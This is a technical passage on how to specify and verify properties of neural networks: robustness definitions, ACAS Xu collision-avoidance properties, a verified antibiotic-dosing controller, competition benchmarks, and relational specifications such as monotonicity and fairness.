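Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with δ = L · ε, because no allowed image is further than ε from c. The converse is false, as the one-input, one-output network f(x) = ReLU(1000x) − ReLU(1000x − 1) shows when c = 0 and ε = 0.1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.001 and then stays at 1. It never moves by more than 1, so standard robustness holds with δ = 1. Lipschitz robustness with L = δ/ε = 10 fails, because at x = 0.001 the output may move by at most 0.01 but moves by 1.

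This network satisfies Lipschitz robustness with L = 1000. A ReLU network has no jumps or infinitely steep slopes, so it always satisfies Lipschitz robustness for some L, though that L may be too large to be useful. Casadio and colleagues say that some models with standard robustness fail Lipschitz robustness for every L, but this can only happen if the function has a jump or an infinitely steep slope.

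Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if the scores are probabilities and η is at least 0.5. Many classifiers end with a softmax function, which replaces each score z with exp(z) divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The results are positive and add up to 1, so if the true label has more than 0.5, every other label has less. With η = 0.4 the implication fails, since the true label can have 0.41 and a wrong one 0.59. It also fails without softmax, because a wrong label can have a score of 0.9 when the true label has 0.6.

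A network can choose the correct label without giving it a high score. With a softmax added, the two-pixel network gives label A a probability of 57.4% at c and at least 52.5% within radius 0.1 of c. Strong classification robustness therefore holds for η = 0.52 but fails for η = 0.55, even though the label never changes.

Standard robustness and classification robustness do not imply each other. Casadio and colleagues give the example of an image that a network classifies as a 7 with probability 51%. Suppose standard robustness allows the output to move by at most δ = 0.1. If a small change to the image raises the probability to 91%, the output moves by 0.4, which violates standard robustness but not classification robustness, since the label is still 7. If a small change instead lowers the probability to 49% and the label becomes 9, only classification robustness is violated, because the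 output moves by just 0.02.

They consider the label-based definition wrong in both cases, because a small change to an image this uncertain should be able to change the decision. This argument is convincing if people read the probabilities. If a machine acts only on the label, the jump to 91% does no harm, but the flip from 7 to 9 could.

They also object that label-based specifications can contradict each other. Suppose a dataset labels the image (0.55, 0.5) as A and (0.5, 0.55) as B. At radius 0.1, the image (0.52, 0.52) lies in the boxes around both images, and no network can give it both labels. Casadio and colleagues recommend avoiding the two label-based definitions where possible, although they acknowledge that the problem is usually absent when each image has a single label, as in most datasets.

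Researchers still use both kinds of postcondition. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) defines robustness by a bound δ on how much the output may change, but its example in Vehicle, a language for writing such specifications, requires the label from the dataset to score higher than every other label.

### From a limit on the scores to a guarantee about the label

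Standard robustness does protect the label if the scores at c are far enough apart. Let A be the label at c and j any other label. If no score moves by more than δ, then

```
f(x)A  ≥  f(c)A − δ
f(x)j  ≤  f(c)j + δ
```

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

```
f(x)A − f(x)j  ≥  (f(c)A − f(c)j) − 2δ
```

If the gap between the top two scores at c is larger than 2δ, the right-hand side is positive for every j, so A keeps the largest score. For the uncertain 7, the gap is 0.02 if 9 has the remaining 49%, so a change of 0.01 in each score can close it. If the network instead gives 7 a probability of 85%, the other labels share 15%, so the gap is at least 0.7 and any δ below 0.35 guarantees that the label stays the same.

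This test can fail even when every image in the box has the same label. For the two-pixel network at radius 0.1, every image in the box has the label A, but the test fails because the gap at c is 0.3 and δ is 0.2, which makes 2δ larger than the gap. The derivation allows for A falling by 0.2 while B rises by 0.2, but B does not rise at all. At radius ε, δ is 2ε, so the test succeeds only for radii below 0.075, half the true limit of 0.15.

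A better method is to bound the difference between two scores directly. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) describes robustness as determined by the margins between the true class and the other classes. For each pair of labels, Leino and Fredrikson calculate a constant K such that the difference between the two labels' scores changes by at most K times the change in the image. The label is safe if each margin at c is larger than that pair's K · ε.

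For the two-pixel network, A − B always equals x1 − x2, so K = 2. At radius 0.1, the margin of 0.3 is larger than K times the radius, 0.2, so the test succeeds, as it does at every radius below 0.15. The test is less exact on large networks. Leino and Fredrikson compute K by multiplying the bounds for each layer, which is quick but can make K much larger than necessary.

### Ties

At radius 0.15, where the image (0.55, 0.55) produces a tie, whether the specification holds depends on the postcondition. If the postcondition is A > B, this image is a counterexample. If it is A ≥ B, the specification holds. If it is class(r) = A, the specification holds under Bollig's rule because A is numbered before B, but it would fail if B were numbered first.

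The non-strict postcondition, "the score of y is at least as large as every other score", has a serious weakness because a network that returns 0 for every score meets it for every image and every y. Such a network would pass both a specification that the correct label is A and another that it is B for the same image. It fails both with a strict inequality, which the Vehicle example uses.

In *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples*, Zhang and Evans (2018) require the smallest margin to be positive in their definition of ordinary robustness, but accept a margin of 0 in their definition for costly mistakes. They interpret the second definition as excluding every costly label, which is true only if the tie rule never picks a costly label.

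Exact ties can occur even in a network with millions of weights, because ReLU turns every negative number into exactly 0, and any upper limit on the scores can make two large ones equal. A specification can avoid depending on how ties are broken by requiring a positive margin. With the postcondition A − B ≥ 0.01, the two-pixel specification holds up to radius 0.145 and fails beyond it, whatever the tie rule.

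### Training for one definition and checking another

In 2021, Casadio and colleagues tested whether training a network for one definition helps it satisfy another. They used pictures of clothing and of German traffic signs, each in ten classes. Their networks were tiny, with 30 ReLUs followed by ten scores. They limited the scores to between −100 and 100 and left out softmax, because their verifier, Marabou, did not support it.

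For each set of images, they trained one network in the ordinary way and three with an added penalty for breaking one of the definitions. The settings were ε = 0.1, η = 0.52, δ = 10 and L = 10. Marabou then checked specifications for 200 test images. The table gives the share Marabou proved.

| Training | Clothing: label correct | Clothing: scores within δ | Signs: label correct | Signs: scores within δ |
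|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Strong classification | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

None of the networks, including the two trained for Lipschitz robustness, satisfied it on any image. But those two did best on standard robustness, so Casadio and colleagues recommend training for Lipschitz robustness, the stronger definition, and verifying standard robustness.

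The settings make this result look stronger than it is. With ε = 0.1, L = 10 implies standard robustness with δ = 1, but the verifier checked δ = 10. It therefore tested the networks trained for Lipschitz robustness against a limit ten times looser than their training target, and those trained for standard robustness against their exact training target.

The large δ also explains how a network can pass standard robustness on all 200 clothing images yet keep the correct label on only 34% of them. If each score may move by 10, the label is certain to stay the same only where the top two scores are more than 20 apart. Training for strong classification may have produced poor results for a similar reason, since without softmax another label can score 50 even when the true label scores above 0.52.

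By contrast, when Casadio and colleagues tested images sampled at random from the allowed region, standard robustness held for all of them and strong classification robustness held for more than 98%.

Later work found smaller gains. In *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025), Kessler, Komendantskaya and colleagues trained a controller for a centimetre-scale drone that glides like a winged seed. The network turns six measurements into one number, which sets the drone's centre of mass, so there is no label to preserve and only the last two definitions apply. They trained for Lipschitz robustness and verified a form of standard robustness around the training points. With a radius of 0.001 and an output change below 0.01, the share of points they could verify rose from 17.0% to 23.9%. They call the improvement marginal and note that they did not match the two networks for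 accuracy.

Training a network to keep changes in its output small can also reduce accuracy. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), a heavier penalty for breaking the Lipschitz limit may make a classifier less accurate, especially on unattacked images. The constant classifier shows why, since it never incurs the penalty even though it is inaccurate. Turning a definition into a penalty is another source of error. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2021 study as evidence of "major discrepancies" when people do this by hand.

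### Keeping the label among the top k

Requiring the output to keep a single label is sometimes stricter than the task needs. EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, gives each image one of ten labels, such as highway or annual crop. An image of a road through a field could reasonably have either of those labels. Leino and Fredrikson found that a network trained for ordinary local robustness gave no label to 39% of the highway images in the test set.

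A weaker postcondition requires only that the true label y stay among the k largest scores, so at most k − 1 labels may have a larger score than y. Jia and colleagues certify this property, with a probabilistic guarantee, in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Checking the property requires the true label, so it can't be checked on new, unlabeled images.

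Without the true label, requiring the set of the top k labels to stay the same is not weaker than requiring the top label to stay the same. Suppose the scores at c are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, and each can move independently by up to 0.1. The first label stays on top because its score is at least 0.8 and the others reach at most 0.6. But the third label can overtake the second, which changes the set of the top two.

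Leino and Fredrikson introduce relaxed top-K robustness, which requires the set of the top k labels to stay the same for some k from 1 to K. For K = 1 this is ordinary invariance, and larger values of K weaken the requirement. At a radius of 0.141, the share of EuroSAT images with both a certificate and the correct label in the certified set rose from 74.9% to 90.8% with K = 3. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it rose from 28.1% to 36.0% with K = 5. Much of the gain comes from the weaker requirement. Training also seems to have improved, since the relaxed CIFAR-100 network could certify a single label for 5% of the images that the ordinary network had rejected.

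The order of "for all" and "there is" matters in this definition. Leino and Fredrikson's explanation in words requires one k that works for all nearby images, but their formula requires only that each nearby image have some k, which may differ from image to image. For example, a network with one input could rank three labels 1, 2, 3 at c, with the ranking changing to 1, 3, 2 slightly to the left and to 2, 1, 3 slightly to the right. The top label is unchanged on the left, and the set of the top two labels is unchanged on the right, so the formula holds with K = 2. But neither k = 1 nor k = 2 works on both sides. The test their networks use finds a single k, so its certificates have the stronger meaning.

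### Groups of labels and costly mistakes

If the acceptable confusions are known in advance, the postcondition can list them. For example, *Reluplex* (2017) checks networks for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS Xu. One of its specifications requires the network to advise "weak left" or "clear of conflict" if the vertical separation between two aircraft is large and the previous advice was "weak left". For a classifier, the corresponding postcondition is class(r) ∈ S, where S is the set of acceptable labels.

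Leino and Fredrikson use a stricter version called affinity robustness, which requires that, for some k, the set of the top k labels stays the same and lies within one of the permitted groups. Suppose the permitted group is highway and river, and the scores for highway, crop and river change gradually from 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. The top label is always in the group, so class(r) ∈ S holds. Affinity robustness fails for k = 1 because the top label changes, and for larger k because crop, which is outside the group, is in second place at both ends.

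For EuroSAT, allowing any label to share a group with highway and river raised the certified share from 74.9% to 79.8%. Allowing the two crop labels as well raised it to 81.9%. These gains are smaller than with K = 3, but the specification defines which confusions are acceptable. Either kind of postcondition can be too weak. If S contains every label, or if k equals the number of labels, every network meets the postcondition.

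Groups treat a confusion the same way in both directions, but the harm is often one-sided. Zhang and Evans give the example of malware detection, where labelling a malicious program benign is worse than the reverse. They write the costs in a matrix with a row for each true label and a column for each label that the network might give instead. In the simplest case each entry is 1 if the mistake matters and 0 if it does not. For an image with true label y, the postcondition is

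```
f(x)y ≥ f(x)j    for every label j whose mistake matters
```

This postcondition allows some harmless mistakes, but it is slightly stronger than forbidding only the serious ones. Suppose a ransomware program gets scores of 0.2 for ransomware, 0.5 for spyware and 0.3 for benign. The network answers "spyware", which is a harmless mistake if the program is blocked either way. The postcondition still fails, because "benign" scores higher than "ransomware". Someone who wants to forbid only the answer "benign" can write class(r) ≠ benign instead.

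The matrix can also contain costs of different sizes. For each image, Zhang and Evans then add up the costs of all the mistakes that their method cannot rule out, and they average these totals over the images for which some mistake matters. If the method cannot rule out two wrong labels for an image, with costs of 10 and 1, the image adds 11 to the sum, although the network can give it only one label at a time. This average is useful for comparing networks, but it is not a condition that is true or false. To get a postcondition from the matrix, one has to choose the lowest unacceptable cost and require the inequality above for every mistake with at least that cost.

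## Turning an engineering requirement into a specification

When a network takes over a task that engineers already understand, the engineers can state what it should do for ranges of inputs, without starting from a labelled example. The oldest benchmark of this kind is the collision avoidance system ACAS Xu, which determines when and how sharply an unmanned aircraft should turn.

### The inputs and advisories of ACAS Xu

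ACAS Xu's developers first stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They then trained networks of less than 3 megabytes to approximate the table. Earlier certification work used tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but according to *Reluplex*, such testing cannot show that these networks are free of faults.

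The system uses seven values. Five are inputs to a network: the distance ρ from the aircraft to another aircraft (the "intruder"), the angle θ to the intruder, the intruder's heading ψ relative to the aircraft's own heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The other two, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. With five possible advisories and nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, there are 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs.

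A network returns one score for each advisory: "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The answer is the advisory with the lowest score, unlike in an image classifier, where it is the class with the highest.

### From a sentence to bounds on five numbers

Property 1 in *Reluplex* concerns an intruder that is distant and much slower than the own aircraft. It requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed threshold. To turn this sentence into a triple, someone has to choose numbers for "distant", "much slower" and the threshold, and give a range for every input that the sentence leaves out:

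```
{ 55947.691 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760,   −π ≤ θ ≤ π,   −π ≤ ψ ≤ π,
  1145 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200,     0 ≤ v_int ≤ 60 }
r ← f(ρ, θ, ψ, v_own, v_int)
{ r_COC ≤ 1500 }
```

Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second and angles in radians, and r_COC is the score for "clear of conflict". Only 55,947.691, 1,145, 60 and 1,500 come from the requirement. The other bounds are the limits of the input ranges.

The networks take normalised measurements, not feet or radians, so the benchmark file contains the scaled bounds in the last column:

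| Quantity | Range in the requirement | Subtract | Divide by | Range in the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance ρ | 55,947.691 to 60,760 | 19,791.091 | 60,261 | 0.6 to 0.67986 |
| Angles θ and ψ | −π to π | 0 | 2π | −0.5 to 0.5 |
| Own speed | 1,145 to 1,200 | 650 | 1,100 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 60 | 600 | 1,200 | −0.5 to −0.45 |
| Score for "clear of conflict" | at most 1,500 | 7.5189 | 373.95 | at most 3.9911 |

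The file actually describes a counterexample, so it reverses the last condition and asks for a score of at least 3.9911.

The scaled thresholds 0.6, 0.45 and −0.45 are round numbers but 55,947.691 feet is not, which suggests that someone chose the thresholds in the network's units and converted them afterwards. They describe an odd encounter in which the own aircraft flies at 781 miles per hour or more, faster than sound at sea level, while the intruder is over ten miles away and flies at no more than 41 miles per hour. The box contains only about one five-thousandth of the full input range's volume, so a proof of property 1 covers very few of the encounters that "distant and much slower" could describe.

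### What the score limit leaves open

Property 1 limits one score but does not compare it with the other four. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,400 and "strong left" scores 10, the property holds and the aircraft turns sharply. If "clear of conflict" scores 1,600 and every other advisory scores 2,000, the property fails even though the advice is right.

Property 2 has the same input bounds but compares the scores, requiring that "clear of conflict" never have the highest (worst) score. *Reluplex* proved property 1 for 41 of the 45 networks and refuted property 2 for 35 of the 36 networks tested. So at least 31 networks satisfy property 1 but rank "clear of conflict" last for some distant, slow intruder.

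To guarantee that the network advises "clear of conflict", the postcondition must require that advisory to have the lowest score. Property 10 has such a postcondition for a distant intruder, but it uses different input bounds and covers only one network.

The lowest-score rule is also easy to get backwards. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) describes property 2 as forbidding "clear of conflict" as the best action, and counts an output as unsafe when that action has the lowest score. Under that postcondition, a network violates the property if it advises "clear of conflict" for a slow aircraft ten miles away, even though that advice is sensible.

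### What the verifiers proved and refuted

Cordeiro and colleagues count nine ACAS Xu properties, but the original paper defines and tests ten. The table gives the original paper's results, with the number of networks in each column.

| Property | Requirement | Tested | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | "Clear of conflict" not the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
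| 3 and 4 | No "clear of conflict" with an intruder close ahead | 42 each | 42 each | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10 | A particular advisory in a particular region | 1 each | 1 each | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | No strong turn at large vertical separation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | "Weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counterexample to property 8 showed that the network's output differed from the lookup table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network. For property 2, they decided that the violation was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after advising a turn they may advise another even when the intruder is far away. The specification was wrong because it didn't allow for this bias.

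The choice of networks is also part of the precondition, since it fixes the previous advisory and the time until vertical separation is lost. The original tests of properties 3 and 4 left out the three networks for a previous advisory of "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds until vertical separation is lost. The paper gives no reason, but with that much time left, "clear of conflict" may be good advice even if the intruder is straight ahead.

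The yearly verification competition now checks properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including those originally left out, where a refutation is weaker evidence of a fault. The six single-network properties bring the total to 186 specifications. Ladner and colleagues report that three of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition solved all 186 within 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47.

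For networks as small as those in ACAS Xu, the main difficulty is now choosing the property. In 2017, the 41 proofs of property 1 took an average of 2.7 hours each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the fastest tool took less than three seconds to prove each of about a dozen ACAS Xu specifications.

### The embedding gap

Engineers state requirements in feet, milligrams or yes-or-no answers, while the network receives a list of real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They model a complete solution as three functions applied in sequence: an embedding e that turns the original quantities into the network's inputs, the network f, and an "unembedding" u that turns its outputs back into something meaningful. For ACAS Xu, e scales the measurements and u picks the advisory with the lowest score.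 Property 1 constrains the scores that f outputs, before u picks an advisory.

Scaling is easy to undo, but other embeddings create inputs that mean nothing. Suppose a dosing network has one input k for whether the patient has kidney disease, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, and computes

```
dose = 4 + 4 · (ReLU(k) − 2 · ReLU(k − 0.5))
```

The requirement is that the dose never exceed 5. The network meets it, because the dose is 4 for both possible answers, k = 0 and k = 1. But if the precondition is 0 ≤ k ≤ 1, a verifier can return the counterexample k = 0.5, for which the dose is 6. No patient has this input, and someone who doesn't notice that might retrain a network that already meets the requirement.

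The exact precondition is "k = 0 or k = 1". One such input gives two cases to check, but 20 yes-or-no inputs give 1,048,576 combinations. Cordeiro and colleagues say that each "or" drastically increases the computation needed for verification, so most people use the interval from 0 to 1 instead. As with the larger sets around rotated images, a proof for the interval is still valid for the exact precondition, but a counterexample needs checking because its value of k may be neither 0 nor 1.

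ACAS Xu avoids this problem for the previous advisory, because each possible value has its own networks. But its angles create another problem, because the headings −π and π are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the input range. In Property 3, the intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the own aircraft, and "towards" is written as ψ ≥ 3.10. This precondition includes a heading of about 3.12, which is one degree to one side of directly opposite, but excludes about −3.12, which is one degree to the other side. Covering both sides requires a second box with ψ ≤ −3.10.

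### From the network's property to the program's

A requirement usually concerns a whole system, such as two aircraft that must not collide, and the network is only one component. Cordeiro and colleagues write s for the surrounding program and divide the proof into three steps:

```
1.  Ξ(f)
2.  for all g,  Ξ(g) implies Φ(u ∘ g ∘ e)
3.  for all h,  Φ(h) implies Ψ(s(h))
```

Here Ξ is a property of the network, stated in scaled numbers. Φ is a property of the complete solution, stated in the original units, and Ψ is the requirement on the whole program. The notation u ∘ g ∘ e means applying e, then g, then u.

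A neural network verifier handles only step 1. Steps 2 and 3 are proved for every function with the stated property, so they don't depend on the network's weights. If the developers retrain the network, they have to repeat only step 1.

The ACAS Xu results in *Reluplex* belong to step 1, and for these networks step 2 is little more than unit conversion. Step 3 would need a model of aircraft motion to show that a pilot or autopilot following the advice avoids a collision. *Reluplex* leaves this for later work and suggests combining its method with an existing analysis of safe regions for a table-based controller.

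### Emergency braking

Seshia and colleagues give the example of a car with an automatic emergency brake. A neural network detects obstacles in camera images, a controller applies the brakes, and the car as a whole must keep a safe distance from whatever is ahead. This requirement is easy to write down because it refers to positions and speeds, which are physical quantities.

Step 3 uses basic physics to work backwards from the requirement. Suppose the car drives at no more than 20 metres per second, the brakes respond after half a second, and they then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second. The car travels 10 metres before it begins to slow down and 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres while braking, for a total of 35 metres. Φ can therefore require the detector to report every obstacle within 40 metres, which leaves 5 metres to spare. The proof assumes a dry road and a stationary obstacle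 that comes into view at least 40 metres away.

A detector that always reports an obstacle also meets this Φ, but a car using it would never move. A usable specification needs another condition for empty roads.

Step 2 is where the method becomes hard. It requires a Ξ about pixels that implies Φ, and the natural candidate is

```
{ x shows an obstacle within 40 metres }  r ← f(x)  { r reports an obstacle }
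```

For ACAS Xu, e was a subtraction and a division. Here e consists of the light in the street, the lens and the sensor. Nobody has a formula for the set of images it produces when an obstacle is near, so a verifier can't use the precondition, even though it is clear to a human reader.

Cordeiro and colleagues describe the usual substitute, which is to approximate the inputs a network will receive with small regions around the training examples. Local robustness around ten thousand photographs of obstacles can be proved or refuted, but it doesn't imply Φ, because a new obstacle may not resemble any of those photographed.

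Another substitute is a learned e. One of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe uses a generative network that takes a distance and four numbers describing the surroundings, and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image. Each specification lets the five inputs vary within small ranges and requires the estimate to stay close to the distance given to the first network. The precondition is now a box with a physical meaning but, as with the slanted digits, a proof covers only images the generative network can produce. The leading tools proved 8 of the 21 specifications and refuted 12.

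### A drug-dosing controller

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) carries out all three steps for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood gets too high. Every 12 hours, the network receives the patient's current vancomycin concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose. The system requirement is that the concentration never exceed a limit C_safe, however long treatment lasts.

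They use a standard model that treats the body as a single volume V. After a dose D by mouth, the concentration t hours later is

```
C(D, t) = D · ka / (V · (ka − ke)) · (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t))
```

where ka describes how fast the body absorbs the drug and ke how fast it removes it. The concentration rises to a peak at t = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke) and then falls. For one patient the constants are fixed, so the peak is simply K · D for some number K. If ka is 1 per hour, ke is 0.1 per hour and V is 50 litres, the peak comes after 2.6 hours, and 1,000 mg raises the concentration by about 15.5 mg per litre.

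The property of the network follows from this:

```
{ 0 ≤ c ≤ C_safe,  36.5 ≤ temperature ≤ 40,  7.5 ≤ white cells ≤ 20,
  18 ≤ age ≤ 89,   50 ≤ weight ≤ 100 }
r ← f(c, temperature, white cells, age, weight)
{ c + K · r ≤ C_safe }
```

With a limit of 40 mg per litre and a current concentration of 20 mg per litre, the postcondition allows at most about 1,290 mg. It refers to the input c as well as the output r, but it contains no exponentials or products of variables, so Marabou, the verifier used here, can handle it.

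This condition on a single dose is enough to keep the concentration within the limit for treatment of any length. Suppose the concentration is at or below the limit when a dose is due. If doses are far enough apart for each to pass its peak before the next, the drug from earlier doses can only decrease from then on. The new dose adds at most K · r, so the total stays within the limit until the next dose, when the same argument applies. Sirman and colleagues wrote this proof by induction in Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof.

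The network's specification is a Vehicle file that uses clinical units. The file defines a function that scales the inputs before they reach the network, using averages and standard deviations read from the training data. The patient's constants are parameters, so the same file works for every patient, but the verifier must run again for each new set of constants. Vehicle produces both the queries for Marabou and the statement that the Rocq proof uses from this file.

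The exponentials in K are generally irrational, so the specification replaces each with a slightly larger or smaller number, whichever makes the predicted peak higher. The safe direction depends on whether ka or ke is larger. The paper's explanation reverses the two cases, but the specification has them right.

The property also had to change because Marabou cannot search for a violation expressed as a strict inequality, such as c + K · r > C_safe. The postcondition c + K · r ≤ C_safe became c + K · r < C_safe, and the requirement that doses not be negative became a requirement that they be positive. No network can meet both conditions when c equals C_safe, because any positive dose then exceeds the limit. Sirman and colleagues therefore apply the strict condition only up to 99% of the limit. Above that, they require a dose smaller than a tiny number ε, which they treat as zero.

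### What the dosing proof assumes

The Rocq proof takes Marabou's result as an axiom. Sirman and colleagues point out that an error in Marabou, or in the step that passes its result to Rocq, could invalidate the whole argument. The proof also relies on the body model and the patient constants. V varied with age and weight in the simulation that produced the training data, but the specification uses a single V for all allowed ages and weights because a varying V would have made the property non-linear.

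The formula for the total concentration also seems to have a gap. It adds up the doses the controller has given but leaves out any drug already in the blood at the start, although the theorem allows a starting concentration of up to C_safe. In the example above, a patient who starts at 20 mg per litre still has about 6 mg per litre of that drug left after 12 hours. If the controller calculates the second dose from the formula, the true concentration can reach about 43, above the limit of 40. A controller that uses a measured concentration would avoid this error, because the measurement includes the leftover drug.

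The specification protects only against overdoses, so a controller that always gives a dose just above zero meets it and leaves the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, since they trained it only to show that a network can satisfy the specification.

### What the competition's benchmarks assert

Few benchmarks come from requirements like these. Ladner and colleagues list 30 benchmarks for the 2026 competition and describe 23 of them. The table sorts them by what they require of the network. An instance is one network paired with one specification and a time limit.

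| What the specifications require | Benchmarks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness of a label or detection | 11 | 2,227 |
| Safety or physical rules | 4 | 347 |
| Other functional requirements | 4 | 337 |
| Artificial or reused problems | 4 | 312 |
| No description yet | 7 | 395 |

Robustness accounts for over 60% of the instances, and nearly half of those come from the sentence benchmark safeNLP. Robustness benchmarks are easy to produce in large numbers because each needs only a trained classifier, some labelled inputs and a radius. The competition exists to compare verifiers, and these counts don't measure what users of neural networks need.

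ACAS Xu is one of the four benchmarks in the safety group. Another uses networks that predict how to run a power grid. Its specifications limit how far a prediction may violate four kinds of rule, such as the rule that the power entering and leaving each point of the grid must balance. The other two benchmarks are about control. In one of them, cersyve, each network is a safety certificate, a function that marks out a safe region of states. The specifications require that the region contain no forbidden state and that the controlled system never leave it.

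Both control benchmarks build a model of the controlled system into the network file, so a single query covers much of what step 3 would otherwise have to prove. The proof is then about that model. In the quadrotor benchmark, the model is itself a small network that approximates the equations of motion.

The group of other functional requirements contains the distance benchmark and one that compares an aircraft taxiing controller with a simpler linear model. A third limits the errors of networks used in databases and video streaming. The last is about predicting how long an aircraft component will keep working, and its specifications include "if-then" rules that map ranges of sensor readings to expected ranges of lifetimes. This benchmark also includes robustness specifications, so the groups overlap.

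The artificial problems mainly test the verifiers. One benchmark uses networks that encode logic puzzles with known answers, and another hides counterexamples where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them.

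## Specifications that compare two runs or two networks

A bank that uses a network to decide on loans may require that a higher income never turn an approval into a refusal. No single decision can break this rule. Refusing an applicant who earns 50,000 a year may be right or wrong, but it breaks the rule only if the network approves an otherwise identical applicant who earns 40,000. The specification therefore needs two runs, and Albarghouthi allows a triple to contain as many as necessary:

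```
{ income ≤ income′,  all other inputs equal }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)
{ class(r) = approve  implies  class(r′) = approve }
```

A relational specification is a specification about two or more runs. Here both x and x′ vary, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs, whereas local robustness keeps one image, c, fixed.

### Hyperproperties and monotonicity

Seshia and colleagues distinguish properties that can be checked one run at a time from hyperproperties, which require checking several runs together. The loan rule is a hyperproperty of the kind they call two-safety, because two runs are enough to show a violation.

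Cordeiro and colleagues use the word for any guarantee that covers all inputs, not just those near the data. The two meanings often coincide, but the two-pixel network's property "A = 0 or B = 0" is an exception because it covers every image and a single run could refute it.

The loan rule is an example of monotonicity, which requires an output to move in only one direction as an input grows. In Albarghouthi's examples, a house's price should not fall as its floor area increases, and surgical risk should not fall as the patient's age increases. The intended condition is r ≥ r′ whenever x > x′, but the book misprints the postcondition as r′ ≥ r′, which every network meets.

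The condition "all other inputs equal" is easy to forget. In the two-pixel network, brightening only the first pixel never turns an A into a B. If the second pixel may change too, this rule fails, because (0.5, 0.4) has the label A and (0.6, 0.9) has the label B.

The monotonicity formula in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) omits this condition. The formula then compares any two applicants with the same income in both orders, so each score must be at least as large as the other, which makes them equal. Only a network that ignores everything except income can meet this requirement.

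### A network and its compressed copy

Engineers often replace a network f with a smaller, faster network g, for example by rounding its weights. Albarghouthi's first specification of equivalence has the precondition "true", so it covers every possible image:

```
{ true }  r ← f(x);  r′ ← g(x)  { class(r) = class(r′) }
```

This almost never holds, because the boundary between two labels would have to lie in the same place in both networks. Suppose that f has the scores A = ReLU(x1 − 0.98·x2) and B = ReLU(0.98·x2 − x1), and that g rounds 0.98 to 1, which makes it the two-pixel network. They disagree whenever x1 lies between 0.98·x2 and x2, which is true of 1% of all two-pixel images. For example, f labels the image (0.495, 0.5) A, and g labels it B. Albarghouthi adds that for a real classifier, most combinations of pixels are meaningless noise, and nobody cares how the networks label them.

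The second specification covers only small changes to a finite set S of images:

```
{ s ∈ S,  |x − s| ≤ 0.1,  |x′ − s| ≤ 0.1 }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← g(x′)
{ class(r) = class(r′) }
```

This specification is more practical, but it requires more than equivalence because x and x′ may be different images. If x′ stays fixed while x varies, f must keep giving the same label. The specification therefore holds exactly when both networks are locally robust around every image in S and give that image the same label. With a radius of 0.2, even an exact copy of the two-pixel network fails, since f labels c = (0.7, 0.4) as A while the copy labels (0.5, 0.6) as B. Adding the condition x = x′ fixes this.

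Limiting the difference between the two networks' scores avoids the problem at the boundary. Alberti and colleagues specify that the outputs of two networks with five inputs between 0 and 1 must differ by at most δ = 0.125 throughout that range. In the rounding example, no score differs by more than 0.02 on any image, so the networks meet such a specification with δ = 0.02 even though their labels differ. The labels can then differ only where the top two scores of f are within 2δ = 0.04 of each other.

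### Indifference to a protected attribute

Fairness can mean that a protected attribute, such as gender, makes no difference to the decision:

```
{ x and x′ differ only in the protected attribute }
r ← f(x);  r′ ← f(x′)
{ class(r) = class(r′) }
```

If the attribute has five possible values, Boetius and Leue use five runs, one for each value, and require all five to produce the same label. They consider this definition, called dependency fairness, too simple for real use, because any network that does not receive the attribute meets it. Such a network can still treat groups differently if another input, such as a postcode, is closely related to the attribute.

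Other definitions of fairness don't fit into a triple. Demographic parity, for example, requires the probability of each decision to be the same for every group. Checking it requires knowing how common different kinds of applicants are, and no pair of applicants can show that a network violates it.

### Joining two copies into one network

Most verifiers check one network over one box of inputs. To check a relational specification, one can combine two copies of f into a single network that maps (x, x′) to (f(x), f(x′)). This construction, called self-composition, has twice as many inputs and ReLUs as f, which makes four of each for the two-pixel network.

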